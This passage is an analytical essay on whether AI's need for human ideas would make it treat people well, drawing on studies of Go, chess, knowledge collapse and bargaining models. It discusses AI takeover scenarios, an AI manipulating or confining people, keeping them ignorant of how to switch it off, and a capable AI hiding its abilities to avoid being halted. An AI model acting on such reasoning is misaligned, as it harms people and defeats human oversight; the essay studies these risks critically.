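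Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, though it is hard to think of another cause for such a sudden change. They also used KataGo to grade the moves, so a player who copied its mistakes would have seemed to improve.

This is strong evidence that people can learn from AI, but not that this learning makes them useful to AI. Today's professionals may be better than any earlier generation, but their advice on moves would still do little to improve a Go program's play. Even in one case where a human beat a Go program, an AI had found the weakness he used. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, had beaten a KataGo program in 14 games out of 15 by exploiting a blind spot. Pelrine had learned about the blind spot by studying the games of another program that had discovered it.

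### Teaching grandmasters

Go players mostly had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play, and teach them to people. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that carried information missing from human games, kept those that another AI could learn from and use, and turned each one into a set of chess puzzles.

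One idea involved gaining space on both sides of the board. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to advance a pawn near its own king, which exposed the king but opened the position at a bad moment for the opponent. The grandmaster who attempted the puzzle chose a different plan and, after seeing AlphaZero's, called the pawn advance "not natural".

Four grandmasters attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. Each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles, and the four grandmasters' combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

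The study had no control group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's. At least one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before studying an idea, but missed its move in a later puzzle about the same idea. The pupils were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected ideas that seemed teachable. The results suggest that people can learn some of AlphaZero's chess ideas, but they don't show how many.

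### Passing a discovery on

A discovery becomes part of human culture only if the people who learn it can teach it to others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people and a game in which players collected points by making ten moves through a network. Players who avoided every loss could earn up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a route worth 400 points a move, which raised the possible total to 2,650.

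The researchers created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were programs that had discovered the best strategy in a few minutes of training. People in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to copy. They saw average scores, but not which players were programs.

In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. Nine of the 15 populations that started with machines were still using it in the last generation, three generations after anyone could last copy a machine directly. The other six lost it. In each generation that learned from others, about 30% to 50% of people in the populations with machines could describe the strategy in writing, so many understood what they were doing.

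But the machines were so successful that by the last generation, every player in those populations had learned from one, either directly or through other people, and the humans in the first generation had no followers left. This did no harm in a game with one best strategy. In medicine, where the best treatment for a disease may be unknown, the same process could eliminate an approach that doctors would later need.

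The researchers had also chosen the strategy carefully. In pilot experiments, people easily discovered simple strategies without machines, but they couldn't learn and pass on strategies that required long and precise sequences of moves. The final game used a strategy between these extremes, which was hard for people to discover but simple enough to learn and pass on. Nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's discoveries would fall in that range.

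### Using what nobody understands

People can still use a discovery that is too complex for them to learn. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. Brinkmann and colleagues note that its discoveries haven't given people new intuitions about proteins the way AlphaGo's did for Go.

A biologist who uses AlphaFold can solve problems that her teachers could not, so she has greater mastery in Levy's sense. Levy can hardly object that she doesn't understand the program, because he points out that even experts often lack a detailed understanding of their tools.

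But Levy's argument also depends on people contributing something to AI. Someone who doesn't understand a tool may still notice when it fails or find a new use for it. The participants in Derex's experiment made their wheel faster without understanding it, but they saw a clear result after every attempt, and an AI can run such trials much faster than people can. Relying on a tool is also less secure than having knowledge. Brinkmann's players kept the strategy after the machines were gone, whereas a biologist who lost access to AlphaFold could no longer make new predictions with it.

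Using AI's discoveries without understanding them does little to relieve Levy's fear for human significance, since his "pampered pets" also benefit from things they can't understand. Understanding may not be enough either, as the example of Go suggests. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said the match had made him realise he must study Go more. He retired in 2019 and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Professionals were playing better than ever, but they were no longer needed in the search for the best move. People still play Go and care who wins, so the game remains significant to them, but Levy also hoped that human intellectual culture would "remain relevant to the frontiers of knowledge".

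### Writing and thinking alike

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that AI is reducing differences among people. A model that learns to predict the next word favours common phrasing, and the training that makes it more helpful tends to reduce variety further. People who write with a model pick up its habits, and their writing can become training data for later models. In the studies reviewed, college application essays written by models were less varied and resembled those of affluent applicants. Writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has also become more uniform, which makes it harder to infer a writer's personality or background from the text.

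The evidence is stronger for expression than for thought. Two people can write in the same polished style and hold opposite views, and a scientist who gets help with her English may reach readers who would otherwise have ignored her. The danger seems greater when people also accept the model's ideas. Dong and Yakura found that writers' metaphors became more alike when they did so.

Preserving text from before AI can't fully solve this problem. It can help an AI avoid model collapse, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that it doesn't restore the independence of people whose behaviour AI has already shaped. This complicates Levy's argument, because an AI that wanted opinions it hadn't influenced might do better to consult the archive than to ask living people.

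Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think that whether homogenisation happens will depend on how many companies supply the models, how much the models differ, and how often people act on AI's advice without checking it. Researchers don't yet know how common unchecked reliance is. AI can also make people more varied by giving them access to information and expertise they couldn't otherwise afford.

### Knowledge collapse

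AI can also reduce how much knowledge people share publicly. For years, programmers posted questions on Stack Overflow, where anyone could read the answers and language models could learn from them. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on the site fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. The average quality of posts didn't change significantly, so the site lost better posts as well as poor ones.

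A programmer who asks a chatbot may get an answer sooner, but other programmers can't find it later. The chatbot's owner may still keep a record of the conversation, so knowledge the public loses could reach an AI.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use an economic model to show how such losses could lead to further losses. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the MIT research centre that published the paper, uses investing as an example. An investor needs to know how shares differ from government bonds and how much risk she can tolerate. By studying investing, she learns about both and adds a little to what her community knows.

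In one model, an AI that gives a person good personal advice saves her the effort of studying, but the community loses the small contribution her studying would have made to general knowledge. General knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation are each more useful in combination with the other, so as general knowledge shrinks, people have even less reason to study. If the AI is accurate enough and people readily reduce their effort, general knowledge eventually disappears. Greater AI accuracy therefore makes people better off up to a point, but can make them worse off beyond it.

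The centre published the paper without peer review. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how readily people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, and so leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also criticises the assumption that matters most for Levy, that AI can't produce general knowledge. If AI can produce it, as OpenAI's theorems suggest for mathematics, AI would lose little if people stopped contributing. But if Levy is right that AI depends on people for this knowledge, its popularity could cause a knowledge collapse that deprives it of what it needs.

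Skills could disappear in a similar way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "codifier's curse", in which experts supply the data that automates their own work. AI also displaces junior workers who would have become the next experts. The former bankers whom OpenAI hired to build example financial models learned their trade by doing such work when they were junior. If nobody gets that experience now, too few people may be able to tell when the AI is wrong later.

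### Substitute or complement

The damage may depend on how people use AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares using AI as a complement, such as asking it for suggestions and then writing your own essay, with using it as a substitute, such as having it write the essay.

Zhong and colleagues build on Henrich's model of copying, where α is how far the most likely copy falls short of the original and β is how much copies vary. They assume that AI reduces both, and does so more when used as a substitute than as a complement. In one comparison, AI cuts α by 20% and β by 5% as a complement, and cuts both by half as a substitute.

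Henrich's formula shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 people copy the same person and, without AI, α is 7 and β is 1. The table compares the learners' expected skill with that of the person they copied.

| How everyone uses AI | Average learner | Best of the 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −6.42 | +0.48 |
| As a complement | −5.05 | +1.51 |
| As a substitute | −3.21 | +0.24 |

People who use AI as a substitute have the highest average skill, so others imitate them and substitution spreads. But the next generation copies the best learner, so the last column shows how fast the whole population improves. With substitution, learners vary so little in skill that even the best of 1,000 barely surpasses the person they copied. The population improves half as fast as it would without AI, and less than a sixth as fast as with AI as a complement.

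In the researchers' simulations, one population started with 10% of its members using AI as a substitute, and another with 10% using it as a complement. The first did better initially, but the second overtook it after 18 generations. When the two kinds of users mixed freely, however, substitution took over because its advantage came earlier.

Group selection can change this outcome. In evolutionary theory, this means a trait spreads because groups that have it do better than other groups, even if it harms individuals. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in three groups. One group started without AI, one with a few people using it as a complement, and one with a few using it as a substitute. When 85% of encounters were within groups, substitution spread slowly between them. The complement group had time to become more skilled, and people in the other groups then copied its members'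 use of AI. In repeated runs with different settings, this happened reliably only when more than about 90% of learning took place within groups.

Zhong and colleagues admit that their model lacks strong empirical support, and critics had already disputed Henrich's original. The results also depend on the size of the cuts. If AI halved α but reduced β by only 5%, the average learner would score −2.95 and the best +3.61, better than any row in the table. What helped individuals would then also help the population. Designers might therefore do a lot of good by building AI that corrects people's mistakes without steering them all towards the same result.

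The model also shows a conflict between two of Levy's premises. He expects AI's innovations to reach people because innovations spread easily between groups. But if every group quickly adopts the same innovations, the differences between them that AI is supposed to value may disappear.

### A private gain and a shared loss

A simple calculation shows how AI could depend on human diversity and still erode it. Suppose 100 people each forecast a harvest, with independent errors that each have a variance of 4. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of only 0.04. An AI then offers each person a slightly different forecast with an error variance of 1. The errors in the AI forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and none with the errors of people who still work alone.

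| People who use the AI's forecast | Variance of the crowd's average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.90 |

Each person who switches becomes four times as accurate by this measure, but once everyone has switched, the crowd's average forecast is more than 20 times worse. No one has a reason to hold out, because one independent forecast among 99 borrowed ones would hardly improve the average. An AI that consulted this crowd would mostly get its own forecast back.

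Human diversity could decline even if every person and every AI would prefer to keep it. Each person who relies on AI gets the benefit, but everyone who could have used that person's independent ideas, including AIs, shares the loss. Overfishing happens for a similar reason, since each boat keeps the fish it catches while all the boats share the loss when the fish run out.

### Would anyone protect the source?

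A single far-sighted AI, like the sole owner of a fishery, would bear the future losses itself and so would have a reason to prevent them. It could ask people for their ideas before revealing its own, give them hints instead of answers, or provide different communities with different systems. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model of AI systems that pool information, and finds that local systems trained on nearby or specialised data reliably improve learning. It also finds that replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

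How many resources an AI would devote to preserving human diversity depends on how long it expects to need people. If it expected to build equally varied AIs within ten years, that need would give it no reason to preserve human diversity beyond then. An AI that planned ahead could then let the diversity decline.

Protecting people's independence could also mean keeping them ignorant. An AI could share a cancer drug without changing how researchers think, but it could hardly do the same with a new theory of cancer. If it released the drug and withheld the theory, patients would benefit and researchers would go on having their own ideas. But the researchers would be working on a question the AI had already answered, so their work would lack the significance Levy hoped for. If the AI shared the theory, researchers would catch up, but they might all start pursuing the same ideas.

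Today's developers are like boats competing in a fishery that none of them owns. A company whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers would lose customers to its rivals, and those rivals would share the benefit of people thinking more independently. A company can still pay people for original material, but it has to make sure that AI didn't produce it. Schaeffer and colleagues had difficulty with this when they tried to collect human answers online.

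Governments could restrain all the companies at once. The Stone Center proposes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, which acts or makes decisions for people, to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible, and patients probably wouldn't accept a medical AI that the law required to be wrong more often. The paper favors improving how people pool knowledge that others have checked. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also find that, in their model, better pooling always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely. This would be much easier to accept because nobody would have to make AI worse, but people who all learned from the same pool might still come to think alike.

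## Would needing humans make AI safe for them?

Suppose AI needs new human ideas and can't get equally good ones from the human record or from other AIs. Levy would conclude that AI has reason to let people flourish, but this doesn't follow from the need alone. It requires four conditions:

1. Human culture is worth more to the AI than the cost of keeping people, including the risk that they will interfere with its plans.
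2. Free and flourishing people produce more of what the AI wants than people it confines or manipulates.
3. The AI doesn't expect to find a cheaper substitute soon.
4. The AIs that hold power act on these reasons.

### What it costs to keep people

Yudkowsky and Soares think keeping people alive would take more resources than their usefulness to an AI would justify. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". They argue that an AI would preserve people only if they were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences. In response to the argument from diversity, they say a superintelligence that wanted varied advice could design many kinds of AI minds, which could differ from one another far more than people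 do and use much less energy. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say the most likely outcome is that AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

They give little evidence that such varied minds would be easy to make. Their examples are chess, where a person now makes a program play worse, and medicine, where doctors who use an AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. In both cases, people help with a task that AI already does well, whereas Levy expects people to notice what AI has missed. Their test is also slightly too strict, because people already exist and an AI that destroyed them might be unable to bring them back. An AI that wasn't sure whether it would need people later might have reason to keep some even if they were of no use now.

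Yudkowsky argues that the principle of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that humans would survive as an AI's trading partners. The principle says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but it assumes that both go on existing. Suppose a woman sells an AI ideas worth $5,000 a year, but her food and shelter cost $10,000. Both gain from the trade, but she can't live on it. Now suppose she has a farm that feeds her, but the AI could earn $20,000 a year by covering the land with solar panels. The AI would gain by taking the farm, even though it would lose her ideas.

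*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are unlikely to share the fate of horses after the invention of the car, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can specialise in different work. But it accepts that although comparative advantage guarantees people work, that work may not pay enough for them to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

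An AI that had spread through the solar system would give up a smaller share of its resources by sparing people. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Yudkowsky thinks an indifferent AI would refuse even this, since it would get nothing in return, but an AI that needed human culture even slightly would get something. Levy's argument therefore works better for an AI with a whole solar system to use than for one that still competes with people for land and electricity, though people would have to survive that competition first.

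Even a little concern for people could also be enough to make AI safe for them. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Its Favorite Things* that AI is unlikely to care about people even that much. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* complained that Yudkowsky had not answered the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that superintelligences might care a little. But Christiano's hope depends on AI valuing people, and Levy's argument is meant to work without that.

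### How many people would an AI keep?

An AI that needed human culture might not need 8 billion people to produce it. Suppose each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount of value, because people increasingly repeat one another's ideas. Suppose also that one person alone produces nothing useful and that each person costs the AI $10,000 a year.

| People kept | Value of their culture, compared with 8 billion people's | Yearly cost |
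|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 39% | $80 million |
| 8 million | 70% | $80 billion |
| 8 billion | 100% | $80 trillion |

With these invented figures, the AI would choose 8 billion people over 800 million only if it valued human culture at more than about $700 trillion a year, which is several times what the world economy produces. A reserve of 8,000 people would provide over a third of the value of 8 billion for a millionth of the cost. The AI could raise that value by choosing gifted people, although nobody can tell in advance who will have a useful idea. Small populations may lose skills, but the AI could keep records for them.

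How many people the AI would keep depends on how quickly their ideas start to repeat. If the eight-billionth person added as much as the first thousand did on average, the AI would have reason to keep either everyone or no one. But Levy's argument requires additional people to keep adding valuable ideas even when the population is very large, and his argument from diversity doesn't show that they would. A patient AI could reduce the population to 8,000 without killing anyone, by discouraging births over a few centuries.

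*Living with AGI* suggests that AI might keep a small population of human caretakers as a backup in a catastrophe. One reader objected that this seemed a surprisingly inefficient choice for a superintelligence.

### Thinking in captivity

People's need for eggs has made hens very numerous and protects the species, but it does little for individual birds, because a hen in a crowded cage still lays eggs.

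The best reason to think that an AI that needed people would treat them well is that misery probably hinders people from having good ideas more than it hinders hens from laying eggs. Levy concludes that AIs would have reason to make sure that people flourish, but his reason is that people could then keep producing "knowledge that they [the AIs] care about". An AI with no other reason to treat people well might make them work on its questions and leave them no time for their own.

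Prisoners can do original work. Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he went on to lead a design bureau inside the prison system, where he and other prisoners developed the Tu-2 bomber. But the government crippled Soviet genetics for decades by backing Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the science, and dismissing or imprisoning biologists who disagreed with him. Tupolev's jailers wanted to know whether his aircraft would fly, while Lysenko's supporters punished people for reaching the wrong conclusion. An AI that wanted human criticism would therefore have to let people disagree with it, but it would not have to let them leave, vote or choose their work.

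People may also be more creative when they care about the work itself. In a 1985 experiment by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, 72 writers composed short poems. Some of them first answered questions about outside rewards for writing, such as money and reputation, and judges rated their poems less creative than the others'. But a brief questionnaire is very different from captivity, and no controlled study has compared the output of free and confined societies.

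A clever AI might be able to manipulate people without confining them. It could decide which children met which teachers, start quarrels between schools of thought, and keep people just dissatisfied enough to go on inventing things. If unhappy people wrote better novels, an AI that wanted novels would have a reason to make people unhappy. The AI would have to let people reach their own conclusions, since it would learn nothing from conclusions it had dictated, but it could arrange nearly everything else, and people might never find out.

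Freedom also makes people more dangerous to an AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne name human attempts to control AI as one likely cause of conflict, along with competition for scarce resources. People who are free to study anything may study how to switch the AI off or build a rival to it. The AI might therefore prefer people to be a little less inventive and to know nothing about computers.

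### Would a curious AI protect people?

In a Fox News interview in April 2023, shortly before launching his company xAI, Elon Musk said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since around 1990, has similarly argued that AI scientists would be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least until they fully understood them.

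Levy's AI wants people as colleagues, whereas a curious AI would want to study them. This makes Musk's argument stronger in one way, because people could fall hopelessly behind AI and still interest it, as beetles interest biologists.

But being interesting to an AI is poor protection. In his 2023 essay "Contra the xAI Alignment Plan", Scott Alexander pointed out that scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, went back to experiments that were much worse for the rats. A curious AI might also learn more from putting people in strange or terrible situations than from leaving them alone.

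Schmidhuber's own theory of curiosity suggests that an AI's interest in people would fade. In his theory, a curious system gets a reward when its predictions improve. It gets none from random noise, which it can't learn to predict, or from things it already predicts perfectly. People would therefore become boring once the AI had a complete model of them. They might keep its interest, but only by changing in ways it hadn't foreseen. Schmidhuber doesn't seem to expect much interest in the long run. In 2017 he told the Guardian that AIs "will pay as much attention to us as we do to ants".

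Yudkowsky and Soares's test applies here too, because an AI that wanted interesting things to study could create some. If it wanted to understand human history in particular, it would have no substitute for people, but Musk doesn't explain why an interest in the universe would lead to such a strong interest in one species.

### Who depends on whom

Two parties can need each other and still have very unequal power. In his 1962 paper "Power-Dependence Relations", the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it:

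power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The more one party wants something another controls, and the harder it is to get elsewhere, the more it depends on the other. In a town with one factory and five applicants for every job, the factory needs workers and the workers need wages, but the factory can easily replace any one worker, who can't easily find another factory. The factory therefore has much more power over each worker than the worker has over it. Emerson described several ways to restore the balance. The workers could learn to manage with less money, find other employers, make the factory value them more, or form a union.

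People who relied on AI for food, medicine and electricity would be like the workers, because they could starve without AI, while AI might only do worse without human ideas. A union would help only if people could withhold their ideas, which is hard because people develop them by talking, teaching and publishing, and an AI that ran their communications could listen. Cows have no power over the dairy farmer who depends on them, because they can't decide to stop giving milk.

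Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when AI's need for people would leave them better off than they were before AI. Suppose people need 5% of all resources to live as well as they did before, and the AI doesn't care about them. If the AI would be only 90% as productive without people, it gains by giving them the 5%, because 95% of the resources at full productivity produces more than all of them at 90%. If it would be 97% as productive without them, it does better alone.

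The AI's capability makes no difference to this calculation, which depends on the *fraction* of its productivity that it would lose without people. An AI that becomes a thousand times more capable gains a thousand times more from human help, but it can also do a thousand times more by itself, so the fraction stays the same. A superintelligence might therefore keep supporting people if they still added enough to its work, while a much weaker AI with no use for them would not.

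Even an AI that needed people badly might give them little in return. If it had far more bargaining power, it would give them only enough to keep them contributing, or what they could keep if bargaining failed, whichever was more. Either could be less than they had before AI. Mohseni also finds that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without an agreement. Levy's AI would value human communities because they differed, which should give each more leverage. But if it wanted a hundred different communities and didn't much care which hundred, it could replace any that asked for too much.

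### When the need runs out

An AI's need for people could end gradually. Suppose human culture is worth three times as much to the AI as the resources it uses to support people, but better models of people replace a fifth of the remaining value each year. After five years, human culture is worth slightly less to the AI than those resources.

People might not notice the change. Mohseni points out that if people planned to halt any AI that became too capable, a highly capable AI would have a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it was well disposed towards them. Tests would then be least reliable for highly capable AIs, which are the ones people would most need to identify.

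Mohseni assumes, but doesn't show, that AI becomes more independent of people as it grows more capable. If people kept finding valuable things that only they could do, the bargain could last. An AI that no longer needed people might also leave them alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking what they had. People would then be safe because their interests didn't conflict with the AI's, which is not the reason Levy gives.

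### Mutualists, parasites and livestock

In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship that benefits both species, and *parasitism* is one that benefits one species at the other's expense. Mutualism appeals to Levy as a comparison because it doesn't require the partners to care about each other. But it often depends on a partner's ability to punish cheating. Soybean plants, for example, feed bacteria in their roots in return for nitrogen, and seem to reduce the oxygen supply of bacteria that stop providing it. People would need a similar way to penalise an AI that took their ideas and gave nothing back.

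Very unequal partners can stay together for a long time. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy to most complex cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they have lasted for well over a billion years. Mohseni notes that most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which gives the host control. A host that stops needing its mitochondria can lose them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion completely after acquiring another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done. Similarly, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

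People could also find it hard to tell whether their relationship with an AI was mutualistic or parasitic. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) models one person using one AI system. The system learns how the person sees the world, which makes its guesses increasingly plausible to that person. The person can check those guesses only by observing the world directly. Someone who stopped checking might feel better served each year while getting less value from the system.

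Domestication is a closer comparison for humans whom AI keeps for their culture, because the stronger partner influences how the other species breeds and who looks after it. Domesticated species can be very numerous, and some live well. But dogs generally live better than hens because people are fond of dogs, not because people need dogs more than hens.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI systems would develop together and do different things, while institutions kept the relationship reciprocal and mistakes reversible. The paper models the physical, psychological and social sides of the relationship with equations that include a term for governance. In simulations, well-governed mutualism led to stable coexistence with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance could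 lead to domination, leave the two sides stuck in a relationship with few benefits, or restrict how they developed.

These simulations show what might happen if governance works, but they can't show that people would be able to govern an AI far more powerful than themselves. Mohseni argues that when people have no leverage left, something else has to enforce the rules. If another AI enforces them, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If a constraint built into the powerful AI enforces them, its designers have already solved part of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI act as people want. Chakraborty's proposal is therefore more useful as advice about what to protect now, such as the ability to undo decisions, than as a reason to expect mutualism to last.

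### Which AIs would pay?

AIs might not pay to support human culture even if many of them benefit from it. Suppose 100 AIs each gain 10 a year from human ideas, and supporting the people who have those ideas costs 200 a year. Together, the AIs gain 1,000, so paying is worthwhile for the group. But an AI that paid alone would spend 200 to gain 10. An AI could get around this by supporting its own community and keeping that community's ideas secret. Those people would be safe for a while, but they would be cut off from everyone else.

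Competition could also eliminate the AIs that support people. Mohseni considers a population in which AIs that keep more resources spread faster. If considerate AIs leave 5% of their resources to people, selfish ones will spread unless penalties take at least 5% of theirs on average. If monitors caught half of the selfish AIs and took 8% of the resources of each one caught, the average loss would be 4%, and selfish AIs would still spread. They could also spread among Levy's AIs if the ones that supported people got no more from human culture than the ones that didn't.

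Having many AIs could still help people. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a simple model in which AIs with different goals bargain and divide resources. A few AIs that wanted people around could then use their share to keep people alive, even if most AIs had no use for them. But the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and a hostile AI might find it easy to destroy humanity even if other AIs wanted to protect people.

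### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose their place in culture without any AI deciding to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because none of them could function without people. States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. A state that got most of its money from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

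Ideas have also depended on people to spread. Some help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, while others exploit human weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence limited the harm an idea could do, since an ideology that ruined its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. If AIs can produce ideas, pass them on and choose among them, an idea could spread among machines however much it harmed people. This could happen without anyone intending it, because each company or government might adopt AI for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs.

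Their early example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies then easily began behaving like it. This shows that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but the pattern spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture could survive without a human audience.

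The need for human labour has led to slavery as well as to the schools and political rights that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Plantation owners depended on enslaved people's work and used violence to get it. The outcome varied from place to place, depending partly on whether workers could leave, organise or fight back. An AI's need for human ideas could have equally varied results.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether culture depends on people, while Levy asks whether AI depends on human culture. Either dependence could change without the other. For example, AIs might still need new human ideas even if most culture no longer passed through human minds. Kulveit and colleagues compare a mild form of this future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, who have new ways to make and share their art but remain marginal in the states that govern them. In a worse form, people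 would resemble cattle on an industrial farm, living inside systems they can neither understand nor influence.

### Survival, treatment and a say in the future

Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories" about how humanity might avoid destruction by AI. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard or because people ban the research. Or it might become extremely powerful but have goals that don't lead it to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals do. In later replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept a fifth story from the philosopher Leonard Dung, in which well-disposed AIs restrain the dangerous ones.

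Levy's argument belongs with the story about AI's goals. Cappelen and colleagues call this story "alignment", but it requires only that AI has no goal of destroying humanity, even as a means to something else. In most of their examples, AI ignores people and might study obscure mathematics or leave for space. Cappelen and colleagues object that developers would then build another AI that stayed and did useful work, so the danger would return. This objection doesn't apply to Levy's AI, which wants to stay near people, but that AI could still compete with them for resources.

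The argument might also fail to show that humanity would survive in the sense Cappelen and colleagues use. They count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful choice as failures to survive, but not AI merely taking political control. By this definition, humanity would not survive if only a reserve of 8,000 people remained, or if an AI secretly arranged the lives of a large population.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised the possibility of people surviving for a very long time in poor conditions. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because an AI that competed with people for resources would have no reason to stop once it had reduced them to bare subsistence. Levy's argument provides a reason, since an AI that needed people might give them just enough to keep them useful. An AI that would otherwise have killed people could therefore keep them alive in misery.

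An AI that needed human ideas might keep some people alive for as long as the need lasted. It would have reason to treat them well only to the extent that better treatment produced better ideas, and it could test how much comfort and freedom that required. Its dependence would give people a say in the future only if they could refuse to cooperate and their refusal would harm the AI's interests. People have some of that power now, mainly because AI needs chips and electricity, which are much easier to withhold than ideas.
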